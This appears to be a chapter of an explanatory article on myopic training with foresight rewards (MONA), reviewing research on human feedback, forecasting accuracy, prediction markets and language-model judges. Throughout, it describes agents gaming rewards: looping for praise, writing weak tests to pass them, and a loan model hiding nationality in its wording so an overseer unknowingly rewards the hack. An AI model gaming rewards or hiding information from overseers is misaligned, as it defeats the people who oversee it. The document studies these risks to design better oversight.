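| 1 | 1 of 7 |

The groups are small, but the difference between the first and last rows is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference is good evidence that trainers look ahead. Only the last of the 19 moves reaches the goal, so ratings of immediate results couldn't have guided a myopic agent along the rest of the route. But the trainers may have simply compared each move with the route they had in mind, rather than estimating its value.

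After training, 35 of the 42 fitted models contained at least one positive circuit. Some trainers evidently tried to adapt. Most trainers gave more punishment than praise when the discount factor was 0.99 or 1, and one trainer whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Half of the trainers who mainly punished still left at least one positive circuit.

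### Tasks that never end

A far-sighted agent avoids the goal because finishing ends the praise. Knox and Stone removed this penalty in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) by sending the agent straight back to the start whenever it reached the goal and counting the ratings it received afterward. In the example above, an agent that keeps finishing would now earn +1 on every step, while one that steps back and forth would average 0.25. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy, so a trainer who rates everything generously does no harm.

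The agent then reached the goal all five times for 14 of 20 trainers at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 19 of 23 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 1$, where an endless sum of rewards may have no finite value, it did so for 12 of 23 trainers. Success rates didn't differ significantly among discount factors below 1.

Some of the far-sighted agents had apparently learned where the trainer wanted them to go, as well as which moves the trainer liked. Knox and Stone blocked the best route after training and checked whether the successful agents could find another way. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 9 of 19 did, compared with 1 of 14 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and none at lower discount factors. They also started the agents from ten cells off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 agents trained at $\gamma = 0.99$ reached the goal from all ten. Such an agent may find routes its trainer hasn't thought of, but there is also a risk of multi-step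 reward hacks.

The good results depended on a planner that recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per move. This is impossible in large tasks, where most learning methods concentrate on situations near the current one. When Knox and Stone gave the agent a planner that concentrated on nearby situations, the median number of moves needed to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250. They therefore recommended myopic learning for practical use and left far-sighted learning to further research.

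### Ratings that depend on the learner

Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people rate the same step differently depending on the learner's skill. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

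In the third round, every dog took the long route. The researchers compared the ratings of its first step, on a scale from −50 for punishment to 50 for praise. The table sets them beside the advantage of the long route, using invented values of 0.2 for crossing the green squares, 0.6 for the long route and 0.9 for the shortest one:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the long route | Mean rating | Median rating |
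|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +0.4 | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −0.3 | −10.8 | −18 |

The long route is better than what a bad dog usually does and worse than what a good dog usually does, so its advantage is positive for the bad dog and negative for the good one. The ratings changed sign in the same way, which is why MacGlashan and colleagues think a rating resembles an advantage under the learner's current policy. The trainer's assumed continuation policy would then be the learner's current policy.

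The middle row doesn't fit, because an alright dog was doing what it always did, so feedback that exactly matched the advantage would be zero. Perhaps these trainers were losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving. The ratings for alright and good dogs also didn't differ significantly. The experiment therefore shows that people were kinder to a dog that had just improved, but not that they calculate advantages.

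MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method on the idea, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. It uses the trainer's rating $f_t$ as the advantage in a policy-gradient update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

MONA's version of this update first subtracts the average score $b$. COACH subtracts nothing, because the trainer is supposed to have made that comparison already. Praise makes an action more common, punishment makes it rarer, and giving no feedback leaves it unchanged. If the ratings are advantages under the current policy, the method converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

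A trainer can also praise less as the agent learns, because the advantage of an action falls to zero once the agent always takes it. This can cause TAMER to learn the wrong behavior. Suppose a burst of praise has taught it to predict a rating of 5 for staying still, and it predicts 3 for moving forward. A later +1 for staying still pulls the first estimate down towards 1. If that estimate falls below 3, the agent starts moving because the trainer praised it for staying still. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect with a real robot. Under COACH, any praise for staying still makes the agent more likely to stay still.

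The researchers also taught the robot five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three that didn't involve combining simpler skills. The comparison was more a demonstration than a fair trial, since one of the researchers did the training and knew how COACH worked.

COACH isn't fully myopic in this form. On the robot, each rating also applied to earlier actions, though its effect faded over time. For the strongest praise, the effect faded by only 0.01% per action. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so an action from a minute earlier still got more than 80% of the credit. The trainer could therefore reward a whole sequence at once, but later praise could also reinforce the earlier steps that led to it, which MONA prevents.

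### Preferences that reflect regret

People can watch two short stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer, instead of rating single actions. Developers usually assume that people favour the stretch with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. In one of their examples, two agents each take two steps, with a reward of −1 per step, but only one moves sensibly. Both stretches have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts no preference, although most people would probably prefer the sensible one.

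The alternative model uses regret, which is how much a stretch of behaviour lowers the best return still achievable. The sensible stretch has a regret of 0 and the other a regret of 4. The chance that someone prefers stretch $\sigma_1$ to stretch $\sigma_2$ is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \operatorname{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} A^*(s,a) - \sum_{\sigma_2} A^*(s,a)\Big)$$

Here $A^*$ is the advantage under an optimal policy. It is 0 for the best action in a situation and negative for any worse one. Regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed. The logistic function turns the difference into a probability, here a 98% chance of preferring the sensible stretch. Knox and colleagues had found in 2022 that this model explained a set of real human preferences better than total reward did.

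If they are right, a model fitted to human preferences learns $A^*$, although developers call it a reward and train an agent to maximize its sum. This mistake is harmless if the learned values are exact. The highest possible total is 0, and an agent reaches it only by taking an optimal action every time, so myopic and far-sighted agents should behave identically. $A^*$ also matches the real reward after potential-based shaping with the optimal value function as the potential. In simulated grid worlds, agents learned faster from $A^*$ than from the real reward.

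Fitted values are never exact, and preferences between stretches of equal length can't determine their overall level, because adding the same number to every score fits the data equally well. In the repair task, suppose rerunning a test wastes a little effort and has an optimal advantage of −0.05. If the model scores everything 0.1 too high, each rerun earns +0.05. An agent that adds up scores can then rerun the test forever, so a positive circuit arises even without a generous trainer. If the scores are too low, the agent has a reason to end the task as soon as possible.

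Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in 1,080 runs, each comparing an agent that added up the fitted scores with one that took the top-scored action. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent did better from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the optimal policy ended the task. Shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't affect the agent that takes the top-scored action, which is another reason to use this kind of feedback myopically.

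### Where the readings disagree

The same action gets different ratings under the competing accounts of what a rating means. Suppose the agent can either reproduce the fault first, after which the repair succeeds 70% of the time, or patch at once, after which it succeeds 50% of the time. At first the agent patches at once 80% of the time, so the value of the starting situation is 0.54.

| What the rating expresses | Reproduce the fault | Patch at once |
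|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the trainer wanted this action | 1 | 0 |
| Action value | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Current advantage, at first | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| Current advantage, once the agent always reproduces the fault | 0 | −0.20 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −0.20 |

Reproducing the fault ranks highest under every reading except the first. A myopic agent that compares fresh ratings within one situation therefore doesn't need to know which reading is right. The difference matters when an agent adds ratings up, or when a developer combines ratings from different stages of training. Suppose an untrained agent usually rewrites the module, which succeeds only 30% of the time, and its trainer gives +0.20 when it patches instead. Much later, the agent always reproduces the fault, and the trainer gives that action 0. A model fitted to both ratings would rank patching first. TAMER's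 designers recommend giving recent ratings more weight, which should reduce this problem.

The difference also matters if the developer adds a separate instantaneous reward, as MONA does. Action values and advantages already include the immediate reward, so the sum would count it twice and train the agent to favour short-term gains.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) used simulated trainers to compare learning methods under three of these readings. TAMER failed when ratings were immediate rewards, though earlier research suggests people don't usually rate this way. It learned well when trainers rated actions by whether they wanted them. It struggled with current advantages, although it has handled them well in other experiments. The paper also proves that a modified version of COACH converges under all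 three readings. But for ratings of 1 and 0, the proof assumes the agent can earn a 1 on every future step, so it doesn't rule out circling in a task that ends at the goal.

Language models raise the same question, because developers often train them on people's preferences between whole replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, which treats a reply as a single action and ignores its effect on the user's next message. Earlier replies therefore get no credit for the ratings of later ones. Knox and colleagues point out that this is odd if the ratings are ordinary rewards, which an agent would normally add up over a conversation. It makes sense if raters judge by regret, because each score then already accounts for the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation.

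On that reading, standard preference training already resembles MONA, with the rater as the overseer and each reply as a step. But Knox and colleagues reinterpret the existing method without changing what it does, so the method's success can't show that raters think ahead. Replies that help only later would test this better. If a clarifying question leads to a much better answer, a rater who looks ahead should score it highly, while one who judges only the present reply may mark it down for not answering.

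## How well people foresee the value of an action

A person's forecasts can improve an agent only if they rank the available actions more reliably than that person would choose among them anyway. Several studies have compared people's forecasts with what happened. None had people score a single step partway through an agent's task, but some came fairly close. People did reasonably well when the options were simple and the results came within minutes. They did badly at predicting how much a tool would speed up a two-hour programming task and which research ideas would still look good after 100 hours of work.

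### Ranking simple options

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had nearly 10,000 online workers press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. They motivated the workers in 18 ways, such as paying a bonus for every 100 points or comparing them with other people. Then 208 academic economists and psychologists saw the results for three of these treatments and predicted the average score for the other 15.

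Like an overseer, these experts had to compare several actions in the same situation. But their job was easier than most overseers' because the effect came within ten minutes and didn't depend on anyone's later decisions.

A single expert's ranking of the treatments had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, such an expert would put about 64% of pairs in the right order. That is accurate enough to improve on an overseer who chooses at random, but not on one who already chooses correctly 70% of the time.

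Experts with more citations, higher academic rank or more experience with the topic weren't more accurate. Students and online workers ranked the treatments as well as the experts did, though their estimates of the general level of the scores were further off, which is harmless in training. Accuracy on other forecasts was a better guide. When the researchers used it and other signs to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, that group did 15% better than the experts. So a developer should probably choose overseers by testing them rather than by reputation.

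### The effect of a tool on a longer task

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the AI evaluation group METR studied a choice closer to an agent's work. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from projects they knew well. The programmers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and then a simulated coin flip usually decided whether they could use the tools.

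| Source | Effect of AI tools on working time |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecasts before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimates after the study | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Yet the programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. In reinforcement learning terms, they estimated the value of a situation fairly well but misjudged the advantage of an action. In training, the value of the situation would cancel out, so the agent would learn from the mistaken estimates of advantage.

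Doing the work didn't correct the mistake either. A programmer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it. An overseer who watches what follows a step has the same problem, because they can't see what the agent's other options would have led to.

The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) ran a follow-up from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. An overseer who had learned from the first trial that AI slows programmers down might therefore have been wrong again within a year.

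METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates a more robust lesson of the first trial than the slowdown. In a later survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Telling overseers about a known bias may therefore change their forecasts, but the survey didn't measure outcomes, so we don't know whether the staff's lower estimates were more accurate.

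### Plans judged before anyone carries them out

The closest match to an overseer judging an AI system's plan comes from Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Experts had already rated a set of written research ideas about language models, some by human researchers and some by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to other researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out one each and wrote a short paper on the results. A panel of 58 reviewers scored the finished work without knowing where the ideas came from. The mean scores, out of 10, were:

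| Source of idea | Overall, before | Overall, after | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (19 ideas) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI (24 ideas) | 5.4 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Experts clearly preferred the AI's ideas before anyone tried them. Once people had carried out the ideas, the human ones scored higher, though with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. An agent rewarded with the first ratings would have learned to propose the kind of idea that lost about two points once someone tried it.

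The first ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would turn out best. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. These groups are too small to rule out a true correlation of about 0.3, and different reviewers gave the two sets of scores, which would weaken any correlation. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so other kinds of research might be easier or harder to judge.

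Si and colleagues found that the first reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might well be ineffective. Such a rating measures how good the result would be if the plan worked, but a foresight reward must also account for the chance that it works. Asking overseers to estimate the chance of success and the value of success separately might reduce this error, though the study didn't test that.

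Some reviewers also gave credit for work that was never done. Six of the AI's ideas called for human evaluations, but the researchers who carried out the ideas used automatic evaluations instead to save time and money. One of these ideas had a high excitement score largely because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. In MONA's terms, the reviewers assumed the wrong continuation policy. This was only a small part of the problem, because leaving out all six ideas didn't change the main results.

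### Longer waits and longer plans

A research project is harder to forecast both because it takes months and because it involves many steps that depend on one another. Over a long period, outside events can change the result even if nobody has to do anything. Each step is also another chance to fail, even in a plan that takes only an hour.

Good evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts is rare. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that most arguments about them rely on anecdotes, since a proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce results. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. In 1988 and 1997, 47 participants in all estimated the chance that certain countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and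 25 years. The 34 in the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The baseline in this table always forecasts the actual frequency of change for the period, which no one could have known in advance:

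| Years ahead | Nuclear status, forecasters | Nuclear status, baseline | Borders, forecasters | Borders, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' errors grew with the length of the forecast, but so did the baseline's, partly because more countries had changed. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third below the baseline's at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth below it at 25. On nuclear status, they did no better than the baseline at 5 years, when there was almost no change to predict, but their error was 44% below the baseline's at 10 years and 30% below it at 25. Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear status but not on borders.

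So a long wait weakened the forecasts without making them useless. But Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, and the forecasters didn't have to predict the effect of an action. These results matter most for agents whose work takes years to show its value, such as one that advises on investments. Few outside events affect the work of an agent that repairs a program in an afternoon, so the number of steps is the bigger concern there.

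If an overseer foresees each of ten steps correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of foreseeing the whole plan is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Getting the whole plan right 90% of the time would require about 99% accuracy on each step. The 35% figure would be too low if errors tended to occur together, for example because one misunderstanding caused them all.

MONA's overseer doesn't have to foresee a whole plan at the start, and an early step can be useful in many possible futures. Reproducing a fault is worthwhile whichever line of code turns out to be wrong. Still, the score for the first step has to include some judgement of the later ones, and small errors in that judgement can multiply. Suppose an overseer overestimates the chance of completing every step by 0.05:

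| Plan | True chance for each step | True chance of success | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Ten steps | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The overseer prefers the ten-step plan, although the two-step plan is better. Optimism can therefore lead an overseer to favour long plans even when it is equally strong for every step.

Some evidence suggests that people underestimate how risk accumulates over time. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues found that most participants whose five-year forecasts were 10% or more gave lower long-term forecasts than this arithmetic implies, though they may have expected the risk to fall. An overseer who made this mistake would overestimate the safety of long plans.

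### What a panel adds

In the key-pressing study, the experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts' forecasts. Its rank correlation with the results was 0.83, compared with 0.95 for the online workers' average forecast.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how many people a panel needs. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two experts' forecasts and $r_\infty$ the accuracy of a very large panel. The accuracy of a panel of $n$ is then

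$$r_n = r_\infty\sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

An individual accuracy of 0.4 and a large-panel accuracy of 0.8 imply that $\rho$ is 0.25. A panel of five experts would reach 0.63 and put about 72% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for one expert and 80% for a very large panel. DellaVigna and Pope likewise found that averaging five forecasts improved accuracy substantially.

Averaging also improved the political forecasts, most of all those looking 25 years ahead. At 5 and 10 years, a more complex method did slightly better than a plain average by using information that only some forecasters had. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that disagreements about the more distant future were mostly random, which a plain average handles well.

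Averaging a panel's predictions doesn't remove a mistake that most of its members share. On average, the 54 machine learning experts in Becker and colleagues' trial wrongly predicted a large speed-up, and asking thousands more like them would presumably have produced a more precise average that was still wrong.

Spending more effort on each forecast may also improve accuracy. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best participants in that large forecasting project spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts, and they benefited from training in probability and from working in teams. Farquhar and colleagues even suggest commissioning entire research projects, but the cost limits how often a developer could do this. Even if five people spent only two minutes each on every step, scoring a million steps would take them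 about 167,000 hours in total. Realistically, people could score only a sample of steps, and a trained model would have to score the rest.

### Prediction markets as overseers

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price works as a shared forecast. DellaVigna and Pope mention earlier markets in which forecasts of whether published experiments would replicate correlated with the results. To use a market in MONA, a developer could let people trade right after the agent takes a step and use the price as the reward. The outcome would later determine the traders' payments but wouldn't change the agent's reward for that step.

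Farquhar and colleagues rank market forecasts below the overseer's own, because a market makes the overseer worry about what the traders know but don't reveal. Their example comes from an experiment in which a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicts the correct decision, so the model gains by hiding it in the wording. Traders might notice the hidden information and correctly predict a high reward. The price would rise, and the overseer would reward the hack without knowing about it.

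As with a single overseer, it matters what the traders are asked to predict. In the repair task, a market on the recorded reward would price a weak test close to 1, while a market on whether every invoice is correct might price it at 0.20. A developer could run both markets and investigate steps where the prices differ widely. This would require carefully checking at least some finished repairs, and it would miss any hack that also fooled the checkers.

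### When the forecast decides which action is taken

Traders have a reason to lie if their prices determine what happens next. Suppose there is one contract for reproducing the fault and another for patching at once. The agent takes the step with the higher price, and the market cancels all bets on the other one. In a common design, a trader who moves a price from $p_0$ to $p$ earns the resulting improvement in the Brier score. If the true chance of success is $q$, the expected profit is

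$$(p_0-q)^2-(p-q)^2$$

This is highest when $p=q$, so a trader who can't influence the choice of action does best by being honest. Now suppose a trader knows the true chances in this table:

| First step | Current price | True chance | Profit from correcting the price, if the agent takes this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.0025 |
| Patch at once | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

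If the trader corrects both prices, the agent reproduces the fault and the trader earns 0.0025. The trader can earn 16 times as much by raising the price of patching to 0.50 and lowering the price of reproducing the fault to 0.40, which leads the agent to patch, the worse choice. The market then cancels the dishonest bet on reproducing the fault, so the trader loses nothing on it and nobody finds out that the price was wrong. Other traders could correct the price, but whoever trades last has the same incentive to distort it.

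One remedy is to choose the step at random, giving every step some chance, and to divide each payment by the chance of the step that was chosen. If step $a$ has probability $\varphi_a$ and an honest or dishonest forecast for it would earn $S_a$, the expected payment is

$$\sum_a \varphi_a\,\frac{S_a}{\varphi_a} = \sum_a S_a$$

The probabilities cancel, so traders can't gain by changing which step the agent takes. But the agent must sometimes take steps that everyone expects to fail, and a step it has a 1% chance of taking needs payments 100 times as large.

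Another remedy is to pay the forecaster a fixed share of the final result. A forecaster who gets 1% of the value of a successful repair wants the agent to choose the step most likely to lead to one. But this gives them no reason to report accurate chances for the other steps, which MONA needs to compare actions. If the payment depends on the recorded reward, the forecaster also gains from recommending a hack.

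MONA's basic training loop avoids the most direct form of this problem because the agent picks its step before anyone scores it. A false price can't prevent the step, so the trader still loses money on the mistake. Over many episodes, though, low prices train the agent to take a step less often, which gives traders fewer chances to discover that it was good. The full problem returns if the developer lets the market choose among several proposed steps, or stops an episode whenever the price is too low.

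## Language models as judges of long-term value

Scoring a million training steps would take a small panel of people more than 100,000 hours, but a language model can do it as part of an ordinary training run. The developer writes a prompt containing the task, the agent's work so far and the step to judge, and leaves out everything that came later. The model either scores the step, sometimes using a rubric (a list of criteria it marks one by one), or picks the best of several candidate steps shown in the prompt. The training program then converts the model's answer into a foresight reward.

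A language model can predict how useful an agent's step will prove without data on how similar steps turned out. However, it will always produce a prediction, and that prediction may have little relation to what happens later.

### Three questions about a step

A prompt can ask whether a step is correct, whether it makes progress, or whether the task will succeed. In the invoicing repair, suppose the broken program starts with a 0.60 chance of eventually being repaired:

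| Step | Correct in itself? | Progress | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | Yes | +0.10 | 0.70 |
| Patch the customer's own invoice | Yes | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Write a test that checks one easy invoice | Yes | −0.40 | 0.20 |

A judge assessing correctness has no reason to prefer any of these steps, since each does what it was meant to do. Answers to the other two questions, about progress and the chance of success, give the same ranking, because all three steps started from a 0.60 chance and progress is the change from there. The rankings can differ for steps taken in different situations. For example, going from 0.30 to 0.50 is more progress than going from 0.70 to 0.80, but it leaves the agent less likely to succeed.

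*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models judge whole research plans, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. The models must identify which proposals reviewers considered methodologically sound. A sound method can give a disappointing result, so a model could do well on this test and still predict results poorly.

### Criteria written for each task

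In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ask the third question about unfinished coding attempts. Their method, Contextual Early Reward, stops an agent after a set number of steps and estimates whether the attempt would have passed the task's final tests. The judge sees the agent's commands, their output and the changes to the code so far.

The same behaviour can be a good sign in one task and pointless in another, so a language model writes new criteria for each task. It compares several unfinished attempts at the task, looks for differences that seem to matter, and gives each criterion a weight. The judge marks every attempt against the same list and must support each mark with evidence from the record. If $r_k(h)$ is the mark of attempt $h$ on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight, the score is the weighted average

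$$s(h) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, r_k(h)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For the invoicing repair, the criteria might be reproducing the fault (weight 3), tracing the cause (weight 2) and rechecking old invoices after an edit (weight 1). If the agent has reproduced the fault and half traced the cause, its attempt scores $(3+1+0)/6 = 0.67$. If it half traced the cause, made a patch without reproducing the fault, and then rechecked the old invoices, its attempt scores $(0+1+1)/6 = 0.33$.

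The real criteria were often very specific. For one bug in Django, a web framework, the judge checked whether the agent used each contradictory result to rule out an explanation. For a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, it checked whether the agent learned something from a blocked program run instead of continuing to set up its software.

When Yao and colleagues use the method to search for a solution, the model that writes the criteria can also look up lessons from earlier tasks. To create the lessons, they found groups of attempts that the judge had ranked wrongly more than half the time. A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the successes with the failures and wrote down which evidence to trust. The researchers kept a lesson only if it improved the judge's ranking. On a sample of 100 tasks, lessons from the better of two agents improved the weaker one's results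 by 1 to 2 percentage points, but lessons from the weaker agent worsened the better one's results by 5 to 7 points.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the criteria used for training after comparing earlier attempts with known results at the same tasks the agent would train on. The judge is still given only the unfinished attempt, but its criteria are informed by past outcomes, as are the predictions of a critic fitted to outcomes.

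### Scores that are right up to a constant

Asking a language model for an accurate probability of success is asking a lot. Yao and colleagues show that the score can be wrong by a constant, as long as the constant is the same for every attempt in a group. Let $v_i$ be the true chance of success for attempt $i$, and suppose the judge reports $s_i = v_i + b$. As in MONA, training compares each score with the average, so the constant disappears:

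$$s_i - \bar s = (v_i + b) - (\bar v + b) = v_i - \bar v$$

But MONA compares actions taken in the same situation, whereas the attempts in Yao and colleagues' groups have diverged by the time the judge scores them. In one attempt the agent may have traced the fault, while in another it is reading unrelated files. If the judge's scores are more optimistic for attempts that are further along, $b$ isn't constant and doesn't cancel.

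Search needs even less. If the agent will simply continue the highest-scoring attempt, only the order of the scores matters. In training, the sizes of the gaps matter as well. Writing $g_i$ for the change to the policy that makes attempt $i$ more common, the update from a group of $m$ attempts is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i<j}(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

Suppose three attempts have true chances of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60, and the judge estimates them at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90. The order is right, so each pair pushes the policy in the right direction. But the gap between the last two has grown from 0.10 to 0.70, and the gap between the first two has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.10. The updates from different pairs can conflict, so changing their weights can point the total update in the wrong direction.

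Yao and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that these distortions average out to zero across tasks. Let $\epsilon$ be the typical size of the distortion in one group's update, as a fraction of the typical correct update. With $B$ independent groups in a batch, the distortion of the average update stays below

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{B\,\delta}}$$

times the typical correct update from one group, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their batches contained 16 groups of eight attempts. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is about 0.40 at 90% probability, and with 1,600 groups it would be 0.04. They point out that larger batches don't help if the judge keeps making the same kind of mistake.

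### What the scores achieved

Yao and colleagues tested the search version on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check each solution. In every round the agent produced eight continuations of 20 steps each. The judge scored them, discarded any that were worse than the attempt they grew from, and passed the best ones to the next round. At the end, the agent finished the chosen attempt. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by two agents, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B:

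| How the attempt was chosen | Nemotron | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| At random from eight finished attempts | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| By the best rival judge, from eight finished attempts | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| By early scores, up to step 20 | 64.8 | 68.6 |
| By early scores, up to step 60 | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| By a perfect judge, from eight finished attempts | 76.2 | 78.6 |

After 20 steps with Nemotron, the early judge did better than a rival that was given complete attempts, and it used about 15% as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). However, the early judge also steered the search, so it could help produce better attempts as well as recognize them.

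Many attempts had also ended before the later scores were given, which makes those scores less of a forecast. At step 20, all candidate attempts were still unfinished on 386 of Qwen's 500 tasks, but by step 60 this was true of only 17. On those 386 tasks, the early judge solved 63.7%, slightly below the best rival's 64.8%. For Nemotron, the judge led at every stage by about 2 points. The judge therefore seems to have some foresight, but probably less than the main results suggest.

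The training experiment is closer to a foresight reward. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, worked on each task for at most 40 steps and learned only from the judge's scores, without running the final tests. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on complete attempts and their test results. In a third version, the agent finished each attempt and received the test results, but training adjusted only the first 40 steps. They repeated everything on three different splits of the tasks:

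| Training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Test results, all steps | 49.7% |
| Test results, first 40 steps | 49.8% |
| Early scores, first 40 steps | 51.6% |

Training on the forecasts clearly improved the agent. Its lead of about 2 points over training on test results is less certain, because the published margins of error don't cover differences between training runs. Early scoring also used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, although that figure excludes the tokens used in the earlier attempts from which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the criteria.

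This is a surprisingly good result for a judge that often disagreed with the tests. Among 21,938 pairs of attempts with different test results, it ranked the eventual winner higher only 60.9% of the time. But a perfect forecaster would disagree with the tests too. Suppose one attempt has a 0.70 chance of passing and another has 0.50. When exactly one of them passes, it is the better one only

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.50}{0.70 \times 0.50 + 0.30 \times 0.50} = 70\%$$

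of the time. The scores also gave the agent something to learn from when every attempt at a task had the same result. Training on test results had to discard or resample 34.3% of groups for that reason, while the judge declined to rank only 9.9%. With just 250 training tasks per split, this probably mattered a lot. A much larger supply of tasks might favour the test results.

The method doesn't offer MONA's protection, because it trains all 40 steps on a single score. An agent that writes a weak test at step 5 and passes it at step 30 may look careful at step 40, and training would then reinforce writing the weak test.

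### Decisions whose reasons appear later

Coding attempts often contain early clues to how they will end. Yao and colleagues noticed that their agents corrected small mistakes but rarely abandoned a wrong theory about the cause of a bug. A judge that recognizes the wrong theory can therefore predict failure fairly reliably, but some decisions offer no such clue.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, tested language models on 502 decisions from real agent runs, 390 in software engineering and 112 in machine-learning research. Some came from two attempts at the same task that took different directions, one succeeding and one failing. Others came from a single run in which the agent abandoned one direction and succeeded with another. The model saw the task, the work up to the decision and the two directions, and chose one. It was shown each pair in both orders and had to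 be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of 14 models, at 59.7%. Accuracy depended heavily on when the reason for the better choice became visible. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already in the record, but 21.0%, slightly worse than guessing, when the reason emerged only after a completed check or more substantial work. This drop is very large, though the boundaries between the levels are approximate because a language model that knew the right answers sorted the decisions into them.

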